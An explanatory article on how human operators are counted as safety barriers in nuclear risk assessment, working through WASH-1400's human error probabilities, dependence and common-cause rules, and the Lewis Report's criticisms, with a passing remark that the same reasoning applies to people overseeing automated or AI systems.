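# Human operators as safety barriers: how their failure probabilities are set, the WASH-1400 critique, and the oversight of automated and AI systems

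## What does it mean to count a person as a safety barrier?

A safety barrier is anything that engineers count on to stop a fault from becoming an accident. Most barriers are equipment, such as relief valves, backup pumps and automatic shutdown systems. A person who can notice trouble and step in may also count as one, and engineers then need the probability that the person will fail to act when needed. That probability goes into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the probabilities of individual failures to calculate the probability of an accident. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of the assessment in which analysts identify the errors people could make and estimate how probable each one is.

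Much of the method comes from nuclear power, but the same reasoning applies wherever a person has to catch a machine's mistakes, whether the machine is an autopilot or an AI system. The main difficulty is also the same. The failure probability assigned to the person has to describe what people do after the machine has failed, but most of the experience analysts can draw on comes from times when the machine was working.

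Reactor engineers calculated the probability of severe accidents because there had been too few to measure it directly. The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, set the pattern. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the study, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in October 1975. Its executive summary describes the risks as "estimated, rather than measured". Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explain in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that no commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt, so a few hundred reactor-years of operation could give only an upper limit on the probability. A more precise estimate required dividing the plant into parts, finding a failure probability for each part, and combining those probabilities. Their review, called the Lewis Report, is the best-known criticism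 of WASH-1400 and also a good guide to the ideas behind it.

### One fault, two barriers

Suppose the pump that circulates cooling water through a machine stops. A control system should detect the loss of flow and start a backup pump. If it does not, an operator in the control room should notice the loss of flow and start the backup pump by hand.

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one fault of this kind, follows its consequences forward in time, and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted outcome to everything that could have produced it. The event tree for the stopped pump has three ends. In the table, whose figures are invented, the control system fails one time in a hundred, and the last two columns differ only in how often the operator then fails.

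| Control system | Operator | Result | Operator fails 1 time in 100 | Operator fails 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the backup pump | Has nothing to do | Cooling continues | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fails | Starts the pump by hand | Cooling continues | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| Fails | Fails | Cooling is lost | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The operator's figure is a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. Its complement is human reliability, which India's nuclear regulator, the AERB, defines as the probability that an operator performs a required mission "under given conditions in a given time interval". The conditions matter a great deal here. In the tree, the operator's branch grows only out of the limb on which the control system has already failed; on the other limb there is nothing for the operator to do. The figure that belongs at that branch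 is therefore a conditional failure probability, the chance that a barrier fails given that something else has already failed. The rule for the bottom row is:

P(system and operator fail) = P(system fails) × P(operator fails given that the system failed)

This rule is true by definition in probability theory, however strongly the two failures are linked. An analyst can go wrong only by putting some other number in the last place, and the operator's everyday error rate is a tempting one. Suppose trainers have watched operators start the backup pump by hand in hundreds of routine tests, and the operators got it wrong about once in a hundred. An analyst who then writes 0.01 in the last place is assuming that the two failures are independent, meaning that operators fail exactly as often when the control system has failed as they do in general. That may be true, but the routine tests cannot show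 it, because the control system was working during most or all of them.

Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. If operators fail half the time when the control system has failed, the plant loses its cooling on one pump stoppage in 200, rather than the one in 10,000 that an analyst would predict by assuming independence. This fiftyfold error would not show up in the operator's record in routine tests. Under complete dependence, the operator fails whenever the control system does (a conditional probability of 1), so the plant is only as safe as it would be with no operator. Analysts have formulas for the degrees in between. The risk reduction that an analysis attributes to a barrier is called credit. In this example, the operator gets credit for a hundredfold reduction under independence and a twofold reduction if he or she fails half the time when the control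 system has failed.

### The attraction of layers

Assuming that barriers fail independently is convenient, and it is also tempting because it makes very low accident probabilities seem easy to demonstrate. As early as 1950, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a safety committee for the US government's production reactors at Hanford in Washington state said it would stop worrying if someone could show that a reactor disaster had a probability of one in a million. Nobody can test a single device well enough to demonstrate such a figure, but multiplying the failure probabilities of several mediocre devices seems to produce it easily.

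Lewis and colleagues illustrated this with an accident that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a hundred, which multiply to one in a million. Each event is common enough for engineers to collect statistics on it, so they can calculate the very small probability from larger ones that they can check. This is the logic of defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between a fault and its consequences.

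The review group saw time to learn as a second benefit. They wrote that the first two events would occur together some 10,000 times before the full accident had even a 1% probability. This figure does not fit their own premises. At one chance in a million per trial, the accident reaches a probability of about 1% after 10,000 trials, and in that many trials the first two events coincide about once (10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100). When they do, there is a 1% chance that the third event will follow. The plant therefore gets much less warning than the group suggested, but it still gets a good deal, because each of the three events happens about a hundred times over those 10,000 trials and a plant that investigates its failures can learn from them.

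### What one shared cause does

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several barriers fail, can completely invalidate the calculation.

Go back to the stopped pump, and suppose that one in five of the control system's failures comes from a stuck flow sensor. Suppose also that the same sensor drives the gauge on the operator's desk. When it sticks, the control system does not start the backup pump, and the operator, looking at a gauge that shows normal flow, does not start it either. For the other four-fifths of the control system's failures the operator keeps the everyday error rate of one in a hundred. The conditional probability is then

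0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

and both barriers fail on about one stoppage in 480. The simple product gave one in 10,000.

Making the operator more reliable would barely reduce the total. If better training makes the operator ten times more reliable, the last factor in the sum falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total falls only from 0.208 to 0.2008, a reduction of less than 4%. A second gauge with its own sensor would reduce the total far more, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared part.

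WASH-1400 itself contains a starker example, involving hardware. Its analysts wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a reactor would all fail to go in when needed, and they took the failure probability of a single rod as one in ten thousand. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion demands, a figure Lewis and colleagues thought so low "as to be absurd". If all three fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, the figure is one in a million. The assumption about that 1% changes the answer by a factor of a million.

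The review group distinguished several kinds of damage that a common cause can do. It can contribute to the failure rate of individual components, which matters least, since ordinary failure statistics may already include it. It can defeat redundancy and defence in depth, as the stuck sensor does. And it can set off sequences of events that analysts had left out of the study because each looked too improbable. This last effect worried the group because WASH-1400 had looked for common causes only in event trees already selected for other reasons. The review's list of events that can start such failures includes fires, earthquakes, floods, massive electrical failure and human error.

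### The ways a person enters an accident

The operator who should start the backup pump has only one of the four roles that Lewis and colleagues listed for people in an accident. An employee's error can start the accident. Someone can unknowingly disable equipment beforehand, for instance during maintenance or calibration, so that it is unavailable when it is needed. An operator trying to follow procedures during an incident can make a mistake that worsens it. And a person can stop the accident, by operating safety equipment according to written procedures or by improvising.

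The fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama on March 22, 1975 had elements of all four. Human error started it. The builders had violated rules on keeping cables apart, which were meant to prevent a fire in one cable tray from disabling safety systems that backed each other up. (The Lewis group filed this under quality assurance, but it belongs with the equipment that people disable in advance.) The staff failed to use water on the fire in its early stages, which in hindsight was a mistake. The fire disabled a range of systems that should have been independent. Seven of the eleven relief valves that could keep the reactor at low pressure failed early. The other four failed together about five and a half hours later, when their shared supply of compressed air ran out. The only water still going into the reactor then came from a small pump meant for another purpose, which couldn't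 keep up in the long run. The staff got the valves working again in time and shut the reactor down safely. The Lewis group concluded that, overall, human intervention had saved the reactor.

So the same workforce can appear in one accident both as a barrier and as a cause of barrier failure. Analysts usually sort these roles by whether they come before or after the initiating event, the fault from which the tree starts. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a 2005 staff guide, covers errors made before and after the initiating event. It leaves out most errors that are themselves the initiating event, because analysts take the frequency of these events from records that combine human and equipment causes. The total therefore includes the human errors but doesn't show them separately. The guide says that modelling them explicitly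 could lead to important insights.

The operator's action in the pump example belongs to the later group, among what the guide lists as backup actions to failed automatic responses. The guide recommends defining each failure of this kind for the particular plant and accident sequence. The analyst should therefore estimate the conditional probability that the operator misses the backup pump in that sequence, given the alarms sounding and the time left.

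A tree with two branches for the operator, "acts" and "fails to act", also leaves out the operator who does the wrong thing. Analysts call failing to act an error of omission and taking a harmful action an error of commission. In 2005 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that risk assessments typically modelled only omissions, and it recommended that analysts doing future assessments also look for commissions that might matter. An analysis that omits commissions includes the operator's chance of stopping an accident but not the chance of making it worse.

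Errors made before an accident deserve close attention because a single error can cause several failures. A technician who misunderstands a calibration procedure will probably misapply it to every sensor on the round, including those installed as backups for each other. The 2005 guide warns of such human "common-cause factors" and tells analysts not to drop from the study any action that could affect several redundant items at once. Specialists are still gathering cases, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Topical Report* (2025) is devoted to pre-accident human failures that affect several components through one cause. In the pump example, the technician's error could be the reason the flow sensor is wrong. The control system and the operator would then both fail because of the same mistake, which may have been made weeks earlier.

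### Who uses the numbers

Plant owners and their regulators both make these calculations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) traces their use by the nuclear industry and the Commission back to the 1970s. In a 1995 policy statement, the Commission committed to using them more. By 2005 its staff used them in writing safety rules, judging owners' requests to change the terms of a plant's licence, deciding how serious an incident had been, and preparing to license new reactors. Analysts elsewhere can use the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). The studies have also grown in scope, and Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) described one for the US Commission that covers a whole site: two reactors, their two spent fuel pools and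 a store of dry casks.

A plant owner who asks to relax a requirement on a piece of equipment may therefore rely on an operator to compensate, and whether the request looks safe can depend on that operator's error probability. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that different analysts can meet the same standards with different assumptions and get different results, and that this was particularly true in human reliability analysis.

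## What failure probabilities did WASH-1400 give its operators?

WASH-1400, Rasmussen's 1975 reactor study, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team reached that figure by combining failure probabilities for equipment with those for people. The human figures take up about ten pages of Appendix III, *Failure Data* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1975), and the rules for linked failures continue in Appendix IV.

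The analysts did not rely on operators at the start of an accident, because the safety systems start automatically and should have the accident under control before anyone needs to act. The analysts included people in the calculation because they test and maintain the equipment beforehand and have to intervene when an automatic system malfunctions.

The analysts estimated error rates with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a Sandia Laboratories method that later grew into the field's standard handbook. They divided each task into small steps, drew a tree that branched at each step into the possible actions, and assigned a probability to each branch. Since they needed the final risk only to within a factor of about ten, they estimated most human error rates to the nearest power of ten. Two specialists worked separately from task descriptions, written instructions and photographs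 of the controls, and their estimates agreed to that precision every time. This agreement suggests that the method is consistent, but two people who read the same material can easily make the same mistake.

### Where the numbers came from

Nobody had a usable set of records on human error in nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator's predecessor, collected reports of errors that had contributed to abnormal incidents, but analysts could rarely turn those reports into error rates. So they borrowed figures from the British and Danish atomic energy authorities and from Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company whose process plants involved similar work. Most of these figures were judgments by technical staff. The analysts took a second set from Sandia's records of people building, maintaining and testing weapons. For these, they had to judge whether a weapons task was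 similar enough to a reactor task in what it required people to perceive, think and do.

Some figures had firmer support. In British experience, workers left large hand-operated valves in the wrong position about once in a hundred non-routine operations when only the valve itself showed its position. The analysts used that rate unchanged.

WASH-1400 had no data on how operators behave in the situation that mattered most, a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a big pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor pours out. No power plant had ever had one, so the analysts turned to two studies of people in other emergencies. In the first, the American Institutes for Research interviewed US Strategic Air Command bomber crews who had survived engine failures, cabin fires and similar emergencies. About 16% of the crews' critical actions had made the situation worse or failed to help. In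 the second, the Human Resources Research Organization made army recruits believe that mortar shells were landing closer and closer to their post. As many as a third of the new recruits ran away, although the task they had been given would have stopped the shelling.

The analysts derived from these studies an average error rate of 0.2 to 0.3 for reactor staff under very high stress. They called this range conservative because a reactor accident might frighten people less than a burning aircraft. But the range may be too low, because the first study covered only crews who had survived, and crews who died had presumably made more fatal mistakes.

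### The stress curve

The analysts used a curve relating performance to stress, on which performance is poor when a job is very dull, best when it is demanding enough to keep people alert, and poor again when they are frightened. They placed an inspector walking round a plant after maintenance at the dull end, with an error rate of 0.5, normal control room work at the best point, and the first minutes after a large pipe break at the frightened end. The caption to the curve calls the relationship "hypothetical", and its axes have no numbers.

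WASH-1400 used a separate set of estimates for operator error, based on the time since the accident began. Operators believed a large pipe break to be very unlikely, so the analysts expected them to disbelieve their instruments at first. They might do nothing for at least a minute, and anything they did would probably be wrong. The estimated error rate was still 0.9 after five minutes, then fell to 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours.

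The main figures, from the analysts' table of error rates and the accompanying text, are these:

| Situation | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Worker leaves a large manual valve in the wrong position, with no display to show it | 0.01 |
| Worker fails to follow the lock-and-key procedure for such a valve | 0.0001 |
| Monitor or inspector fails to notice an operator's initial error | 0.1 |
| Next shift fails to check equipment when no checklist requires it | 0.1 |
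| Inspector without a checklist misses a wrongly set valve on a walk-round | 0.5 |
| Anyone under very high stress, with dangerous events happening quickly | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Operator, first minute after a large pipe break | Correct action unlikely |
| Operator, 5 minutes after | 0.9 |
| Operator, 30 minutes after | 0.1 |
| Operator, several hours after | 0.01 |
| Operator, 7 days after | Normal rate for the task |

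WASH-1400 assumed a higher operator error rate early in an accident than in everyday work. An analyst who credits an operator with acting correctly five minutes after a large pipe break can claim only a 10% reduction in risk from that action.

The error rate falls over time because the analysts assumed, as they stated openly, that "things do get better". They supposed that automatic systems and operators would together gradually bring the plant under control, and that people would calm down as this happened. The table lists error rates by time since the pipe broke, so it is a poor guide to a plant in which the automatic systems have failed and conditions are still getting worse after half an hour.

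The analysts made one exception for people who had to correct something in very little time. Following a theory of behaviour under time pressure, they supposed that the error rate doubles after each attempt that goes wrong or does not have the intended effect. An operator who starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4, then 0.8, and then to certain failure. The chance of failing four times in a row is

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.064

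If the attempts were independent, the probability would be 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, which is forty times smaller. Under this rule, the operator's error rate can rise even if the operator has not made a mistake. If an operator presses the right button but a broken pump does not start, the next action is also more likely to go wrong, so the error rate depends on whether the equipment is working.

### What the analysts saw at the plants

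The analysts adjusted their basic rates for performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make an error more or less likely. They judged these factors by visiting plants, watching people work and interviewing them.

The analysts thought highly of the staff's understanding of normal operation. One operator, whom his supervisor rated below average for the site, could explain thoroughly how the reactor worked. They thought much less of the equipment and paperwork. The control panels departed from design standards normal for military systems, with similar switches close together and nothing to show which belonged to which process. The written procedures reminded them of military maintenance manuals from twenty years earlier. Emergency procedures had no distinctive binder, and poor indexing made a particular one hard to find. Workers would complete several tasks and then tick them all off the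 checklist together, which makes it easier to miss one.

Routine could also make people see what they expected. One technician had done a long calibration so often that he knew in advance what each instrument should show, and the readings were almost never out of range. The analysts estimated a probability of 0.01 that he would mistake an out-of-range reading for a normal one.

The finding most relevant to operators who back up automatic systems came from an informal test. The sites did not often practice for major emergencies, so the analysts asked operators to talk through what they would do. The operators could explain the general idea, but they were not always sure where to find the switches and displays they would need if the automatic safety systems failed. The analysts warned against reading too much into a conversation about a hypothetical accident, but the result was one of their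 reasons for choosing high error rates for the period just after a major accident begins.

### How the study linked one error to another

The analysts called dependence between human actions "coupling" and used four levels of it. With no coupling, the errors are independent and their probabilities multiply. This suited tasks that were dissimilar or far apart in space and time, although a shared condition such as the stress of an accident could still raise both error rates. With complete coupling, if one error occurs, the other always does too. For instance, where a single line in a procedure covered opening two valves, the analysts assumed the operator would open both or neither.

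Loose coupling lies between these. Their example was a pair of padlocked test valves that a worker was supposed to open, use and close one after the other. A worker might save time by opening both at the start and closing both at the end, and could then forget both together. The chance of forgetting one valve was 0.01. If the errors were independent, the chance of forgetting both would be 0.0001, and under complete coupling it would be 0.01. The analysts took the geometric mean of these two limits, which is the square root of their product:

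√(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001

This is ten times the independent figure and a tenth of the fully dependent one. It means a worker who has forgotten one valve has a 10% chance of forgetting the other.

Using the geometric mean assumes that rarer errors are less strongly linked, which nothing about human behaviour requires. If each of two errors has probability *p*, the limits are *p*² and *p*, and the rule makes the chance of the second error, given the first, equal to √*p*. That is 10% when *p* is 0.01, but only 1% when *p* is 0.0001. Yet a worker who almost never forgets a valve may still forget both whenever he forgets one.

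For tight coupling the analysts estimated the conditional probabilities directly. A technician had to calibrate three amplifiers in the system that shuts down the reactor. The chance of setting the first one wrongly was 0.01. Having done so, he had a 0.1 chance of carrying the same wrong setting over to the second, and if he got the second wrong he was certain to get the third wrong. The chance of three wrong amplifiers was therefore 0.001, the same as for two. Loose coupling would have given 0.0001 for all three. (The analysts then reduced the effect of the error because later checks would probably catch it.)

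The analysts were less strict in another calibration example. They gave a technician a 0.01 probability of using the wrong scale on a voltmeter and so miscalibrating a whole rack of instruments. If the second rack also seemed badly out of adjustment, he should suspect the test procedure. The analysts gave him a 0.01 chance of missing this clue, and the same chance at the third and fourth racks. The product is one in a hundred million, and they treated the error as negligible. But a technician who has recalibrated the second rack without becoming suspicious seems quite likely to do the same at the third. If he were certain to carry on, as with the third amplifier, the result would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 × 1, or one in 10,000.

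The analysts used no final estimate below one in 100,000 for such products, because most specialists, having seen "the impossible" happen, distrusted any lower error rate except for the simplest acts.

### Bounding what they could not measure

Appendix IV of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study deals with common-cause failures of every kind, under the name "common mode failures". Its authors began with a quick test of whether dependence could matter. Two barriers cannot both fail more often than either one fails, so

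P(A and B both fail) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

Their example was a pair of pumps, each of which fails to start one time in a thousand. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in a million demands. However strongly a shared cause links them, they cannot both fail more than once in a thousand demands. If the whole system fails at least that often for other reasons, the link barely affects the answer and the analyst can stop there. If the system appears much more reliable than that, the analyst has to investigate the link.

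The two barriers can have different failure probabilities. If one fails once in 100,000 demands and the other once in a hundred, the probability that both fail is one in ten million if they are independent, and its upper limit is one in 100,000. If each figure might be wrong by a factor of ten, the analyst can apply the same rule to the pessimistic values, which raises the limit to one in 10,000.

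The limit can be used only if each barrier's failure probability already includes failures from the shared cause, or if those failures are too rare to change it. Suppose a control system fails one time in ten, and an operator makes a mistake in one routine test out of a hundred. By the rule, it seems that both fail at most one time in a hundred. But if the operator fails half the time when the control system has failed, both fail one time in twenty. The limit is wrong here because the routine tests left out the operator's mistakes during control system failures. The arithmetic would be sound with an operator's error rate from real accidents, but the analysts lacked such data.

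### When a second person checks

A colleague who checks the work is another human barrier, and the analysts gave more credit to some kinds of checking than to others. They gave a lot of credit to a two-person team that calibrated water-level sensors. One person adjusted the instruments while the other read and recorded the values, and then they swapped roles for a functional test. The analysts gave little credit to casual checking, because someone who is only passively watching misses an error about half the time. They gave very little to a signature confirming that a task was complete, because people who often sign the same form soon do it without thinking.

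The analysts found that checking was best in calibration work, weaker when operators moved valves from the control room, and weakest in maintenance. As a separate safeguard, maintenance staff tested repaired equipment before returning it to service.

### The valve switches, number by number

The analysts published one worked example in detail, a task that operators must do after a large pipe break. Emergency pumps first move water from a storage tank into the reactor. After about 20 to 30 minutes the tank is nearly empty, and operators must open two valves, 1860A and 1860B, so that the pumps can draw on the water collected at the bottom of the containment building. This is step 4.8.1 of the plant's emergency procedure. An alarm sounds when the tank is down to 14.5%, and about two minutes later, at 7%, the operators must move more valves.

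The analysts considered two ways to fail. The crew might not act in time, or someone might act but turn the wrong switches.

| Part of the calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three people in the control room miss the need to act (0.1 each) | 0.001 |
| All three also miss the falling level on the meter (0.5 each, giving 0.125, which they rounded) | 0.1 |
| Nobody acts before the alarm | 0.0001 |
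| All three fail to act in the two minutes after the alarm (0.1 each) | 0.001 |
| **Crew does not act in time** | **0.0000001** |
| Operator acts but chooses the wrong pair of switches | 0.01 |
| The wrong pair is 1863A and 1863B, next to the right one | 0.75 |
| Operator does not notice the mistake at the 7% level | 0.1 |
| **Operator moves the wrong valves and does not notice** | **0.00075** |

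The basic rate of 0.1 comes from the estimate for half an hour after a pipe break. For choosing the wrong switches the analysts thought it too high and used 0.01. They gave no credit for a colleague's check here, because operators tended not to regard picking the wrong switch as a credible error, and so nobody was likely to look. The chance to recover comes at the 7% level, when the procedure tells the operator to open 1863A and 1863B. Finding them open already should show that something is wrong. (The analysts wrote "close" at this point, but the procedure they quoted says to open them, and their argument makes sense only that way.)

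They rounded the second result to 0.001 and dropped the first as too small to matter, while conceding that anyone should be sceptical of such a low figure.

The estimate of one in ten million deserves the scepticism because it assumes that three people in the same room, in the same emergency, would overlook the same thing independently, and that those who had missed it before the alarm would also respond to the alarm independently. The analysts' own rule for loose coupling would have given 0.01 for each of the two crew failures and 0.25 for the meter, or about one in 40,000 overall. That is 250 times higher, but still much lower than the risk of turning the wrong switches. If the three people acted as one person, the probability would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.005. The failure that the analysts dropped would then be nearly seven times as likely as turning the wrong switches, which they kept.

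The second result also leaves something out. A quarter of the wrong choices involve some other pair of switches, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and the final sum doesn't include them. Some of these might be easy to notice and correct, but the example gives no recovery figure. Without any recovery, they would raise the total from 0.00075 to 0.00325.

### An accident that depends on the operator

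The valve switches matter because a failure to change over to the second water supply can lead to a core melt. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* cites a WASH-1400 accident sequence, AH-ε, whose frequency depends heavily on whether operators align the systems properly. A stands for a large pipe break, H for the failure of emergency cooling after the changeover, and ε for the molten core melting through the base of the containment building.

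A rough calculation shows how much the one mistake in the worked example could add to this sequence. From General Electric's records of pipe failures in conventional power stations, the analysts derived a rate of about nine large breaks per 100,000 reactor-years. Multiplying by the 0.001 for the wrong switches gives

0.00009 × 0.001 = 0.00000009 per reactor-year

or about one in 11 million, if nobody corrects the error later. The full sequence is more likely than this, because pumps and valves can also fail and operators can make mistakes at the later steps. Against a total of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years the contribution is tiny, mainly because large pipe breaks are so rare. Once a pipe has broken, however, the core depends on someone turning the right two switches.

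In the boiling-water reactor, the other type that Rasmussen's team examined, the main reason one of the cooling systems might fail was that an operator might not turn on its four redundant pumps. The analysts recognised that an operator who did not start the first pump would very probably not start the others, so having four pumps gave little protection against this error.

### Which dependences the study included

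WASH-1400 treated some failures as dependent on others. When one system's failure made another useless, the analysts removed the second from that branch of the event tree. They also defined later failures on the assumption that particular systems had already failed, and called the resulting fault trees "conditional". They linked human errors that the same person could make in several places, and raised error rates to account for the stress of an accident. Hamza notes that the study's model did not assume human failures were independent, because that assumption can produce unrealistically small probabilities.

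These corrections strongly affected the study's final risk figures, mainly because of the links between systems that the analysts had built into the event trees. The links that remained when they calculated the probabilities in the trees often mattered less. In many systems a single component or human error was already the most likely cause of failure, so a link between two less likely failures could not add much. The exceptions included systems in which one human cause produced several failures. Human errors were sometimes the largest contributors, because people had higher basic failure rates than most equipment.

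The analysts did much less to account for links between different people's errors. Their rule for human errors in the fault trees depended on whether the same operator could perform all the acts, and in the worked example they treated three colleagues' failures as independent. The example also omits a faulty water-level meter, which could mislead everyone in the room at once.

WASH-1400 also left misunderstanding out of some of its basic rates. Two entries in its table, for choosing a switch that looks different from the right one or is in a different place, exclude cases in which the operator misreads the situation and believes the wrong switch is correct. An operator who misunderstands the accident may take several wrong actions based on the same belief, and a colleague who shares that belief will see no reason to correct them.

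The last gap is that WASH-1400 gives no separate error rate for operators whose automatic systems have failed. The analysts chose high error rates for the period after a large pipe break, partly because operators seemed unsure how to take over from failed automatic systems. But those rates depend on the minutes since the break. Apart from the doubling rule for hurried corrections, an operator half an hour into an accident starts from the same error rate of 0.1 whether or not the automatic systems have worked.

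## What did reviewers say about WASH-1400's treatment of operators?

Most reviewers of WASH-1400 paid little attention to how it treated operators. They wrote about its statistics, its treatment of common causes and the Executive Summary that presented its results to the public. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the technical criticism in 1977 and 1978, were surprised to find so few comments on human factors, since the study's overall risk figures depended significantly on certain human error rates. The group admitted that none of its seven members had professional expertise in human factors, so they relied heavily on outside advice.

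The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up the group in July 1977 because Congressman Morris Udall had written to it with misgivings about the study, especially its Executive Summary. The Commission chose some past critics of the study, some past defenders and some people who had stayed out of the argument.

Many organisations had already commented by then, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society, the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Electric Power Research Institute. As far as the Lewis group knew, every reviewer had trouble following the study's reasoning from one volume to the next. Reviewers also had little time between the draft and the final version, and a large share of the people competent to check the study worked in the reactor industry. These obstacles may partly explain why so few people examined the pages on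 human error.

### Looking for shared causes

The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the US electricity industry, hired a company called Science Applications to review the draft critically. Some of the reviewers had worked on WASH-1400, and they thought well of its methods. Erdmann, Fullwood and colleagues (1977) summarised the faults they had found in *Probabilistic Safety Analysis*. Their main complaint about the treatment of people was that the draft did not separate the risk from operators and maintenance crews from the risk from equipment failures or outside events. Designers and maintenance managers could have used that information.

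Erdmann and colleagues also wrote that the analysts looked for common-cause failures throughout the study but never developed a systematic way to find them. They suggested a computer search for components that belonged to more than one system. Such a search could find a flow sensor that feeds both a control system and the operator's gauge, as long as someone had listed the gauge as part of the operator's task, but it could not find a mistaken belief shared by everyone in the control room.

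The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), a more hostile review, challenged the government's use of WASH-1400 as proof that reactors were safe. The Lewis group gave a separate section to the organisation's allegations about quality assurance, the checks meant to ensure that a plant matches its design. Those allegations also concern human work, but mostly that of builders and inspectors rather than operators.

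The study's formula for common-cause failures caused the most uproar. Lewis and colleagues explained that the formula was so well defined that critics could show it was wrong, whereas arguments over more subjective matters tended to end with each side contradicting the other. Human error rates were mostly matters of judgment, which may be another reason they escaped attention.

The reasoning behind the formula starts soundly. If analysts do not know which model of a system is right, they can calculate the failure probability under each model and average the results, giving more weight to the models they believe more:

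P(failure) = sum over all models of P(failure in the model) × P(the model is right)

The analysts could not list every possible model, so they used two extremes and took the square root of their product. For the three neighbouring control rods, the extremes were one in a trillion and one in a million, which gave one in a billion. An analyst who thought the two models equally likely would have taken their ordinary average, about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

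The Lewis group wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The square root is justified only if the analysts' beliefs follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve drawn on a scale of powers of ten) and the two models are equally far from its centre. The group saw no reason to accept either assumption. Even if both were true, the square root would give the median, which is lower than the average the formula calls for.

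The group preferred to use operating experience where there was any. Testers had once found the emergency shutdown system of a US-designed reactor in Germany out of order. One failure in 659 reactor-years is a rate of about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failure of this kind would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be out of order when needed was

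0.0015 × 2/52 = 0.00006

or about one in 17,000. This is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. It rests on a single event, but it suggests that the study's figure for the shutdown system was much less wrong than the method behind it.

The Lewis group did not extend its objection to human errors, although the analysts had used the same square root for them. For the two padlocked valves, the square root gave a probability of 0.001 that a worker would forget both, whereas an ordinary average gives about 0.005. The choice of average changes this result by a factor of five, compared with 500 for the control rods. The difference is smaller because people make errors much more often than good equipment fails, which brings the two extremes closer together.

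The analysts also used the square-root formula for earthquakes. They assumed that at least two safety systems had to fail before the core could melt, applied the formula to a pair of systems, and forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an earthquake stresses the whole plant at once.

The reviewers thought the best protection was to deal with the events that trigger common-cause failures, since most of these were known and could be counted. Human error was on their list, but it is harder to guard against in this way. Builders can contain a fire by keeping cables apart, but an operator's mistaken belief can affect every system the operator controls. In discussing common causes, the reviewers did not explain how an analyst would put a limit on this effect.

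### How uncertain were the figures?

WASH-1400 gave its results an uncertainty factor of five, so its estimated core melt probability of one in 20,000 per reactor per year could range from about one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. The Lewis group was certain that this range was too narrow but could not say how wide it should have been. It had found errors in both directions, so it also could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

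Several of its reasons had nothing to do with people. The analysts had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred, without allowing for differences between plants. They had defended their method by showing that fault trees predicted 50 observed failure rates to within a factor of four. The Lewis group replied that the successful predictions were for simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depended on a single component.

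Doubts about the data predated the study. *WASH-1400*, Bartel's (2016) history of the project, quotes a letter from Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, who was sceptical that adequate failure-rate data existed for predicting severe accidents.

Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgment in general. They compared it to betting on horses, where the final odds are only opinions but agree remarkably well with the results over many races. They worried about cases in which the experts had no experience, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. The first half hour after a large pipe break seems to be another such case, since no power plant had ever had such a break.

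The group was also unsure whether the analysts had found all the important accidents. Some members thought accidents missing from the study might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. One of them, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that the risk of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The group was not convinced that accidents started by fires, earthquakes or human error contributed as little to the risk as WASH-1400 concluded.

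### The valves at Browns Ferry

The Lewis group could test WASH-1400 against a real accident, the Browns Ferry fire, which happened seven months before the final version came out. Nobody reading the study would have identified fire as an important cause of accidents. Rasmussen's team did analyze the fire in an appendix, where they estimated that the chance of a core melt, once the fire had started, was one in 300.

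Part of that analysis concerned the last four relief valves, which failed together after five and a half hours. Earlier in the fire the reactor had been boiling off water faster, so losing the valves then would have been more dangerous. To find out how likely this had been, the analysts assumed that the valves failed at random, with the same chance of failing in every minute. The probability of a failure before time *t* is then

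1 − e^(−t/T)

where *T* is the average time to failure. The analysts had seen only one failure time, so they used five and a half hours for *T*. The chance that the valves would fail sooner than they did was therefore 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

The 63% figure contains no information about the valves, because anyone who sets *T* equal to the one observed time will get 63%, whether that time was five minutes or five years. The Lewis group applied the same reasoning to a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank of petrol. The formula gives the car about a 14% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

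The valves had opened repeatedly to keep the pressure down and had used up their shared supply of compressed air. Someone who knew how much air the tank held and how much each opening used could have estimated when the valves would stop working. It would also have been obvious that all four would stop together.
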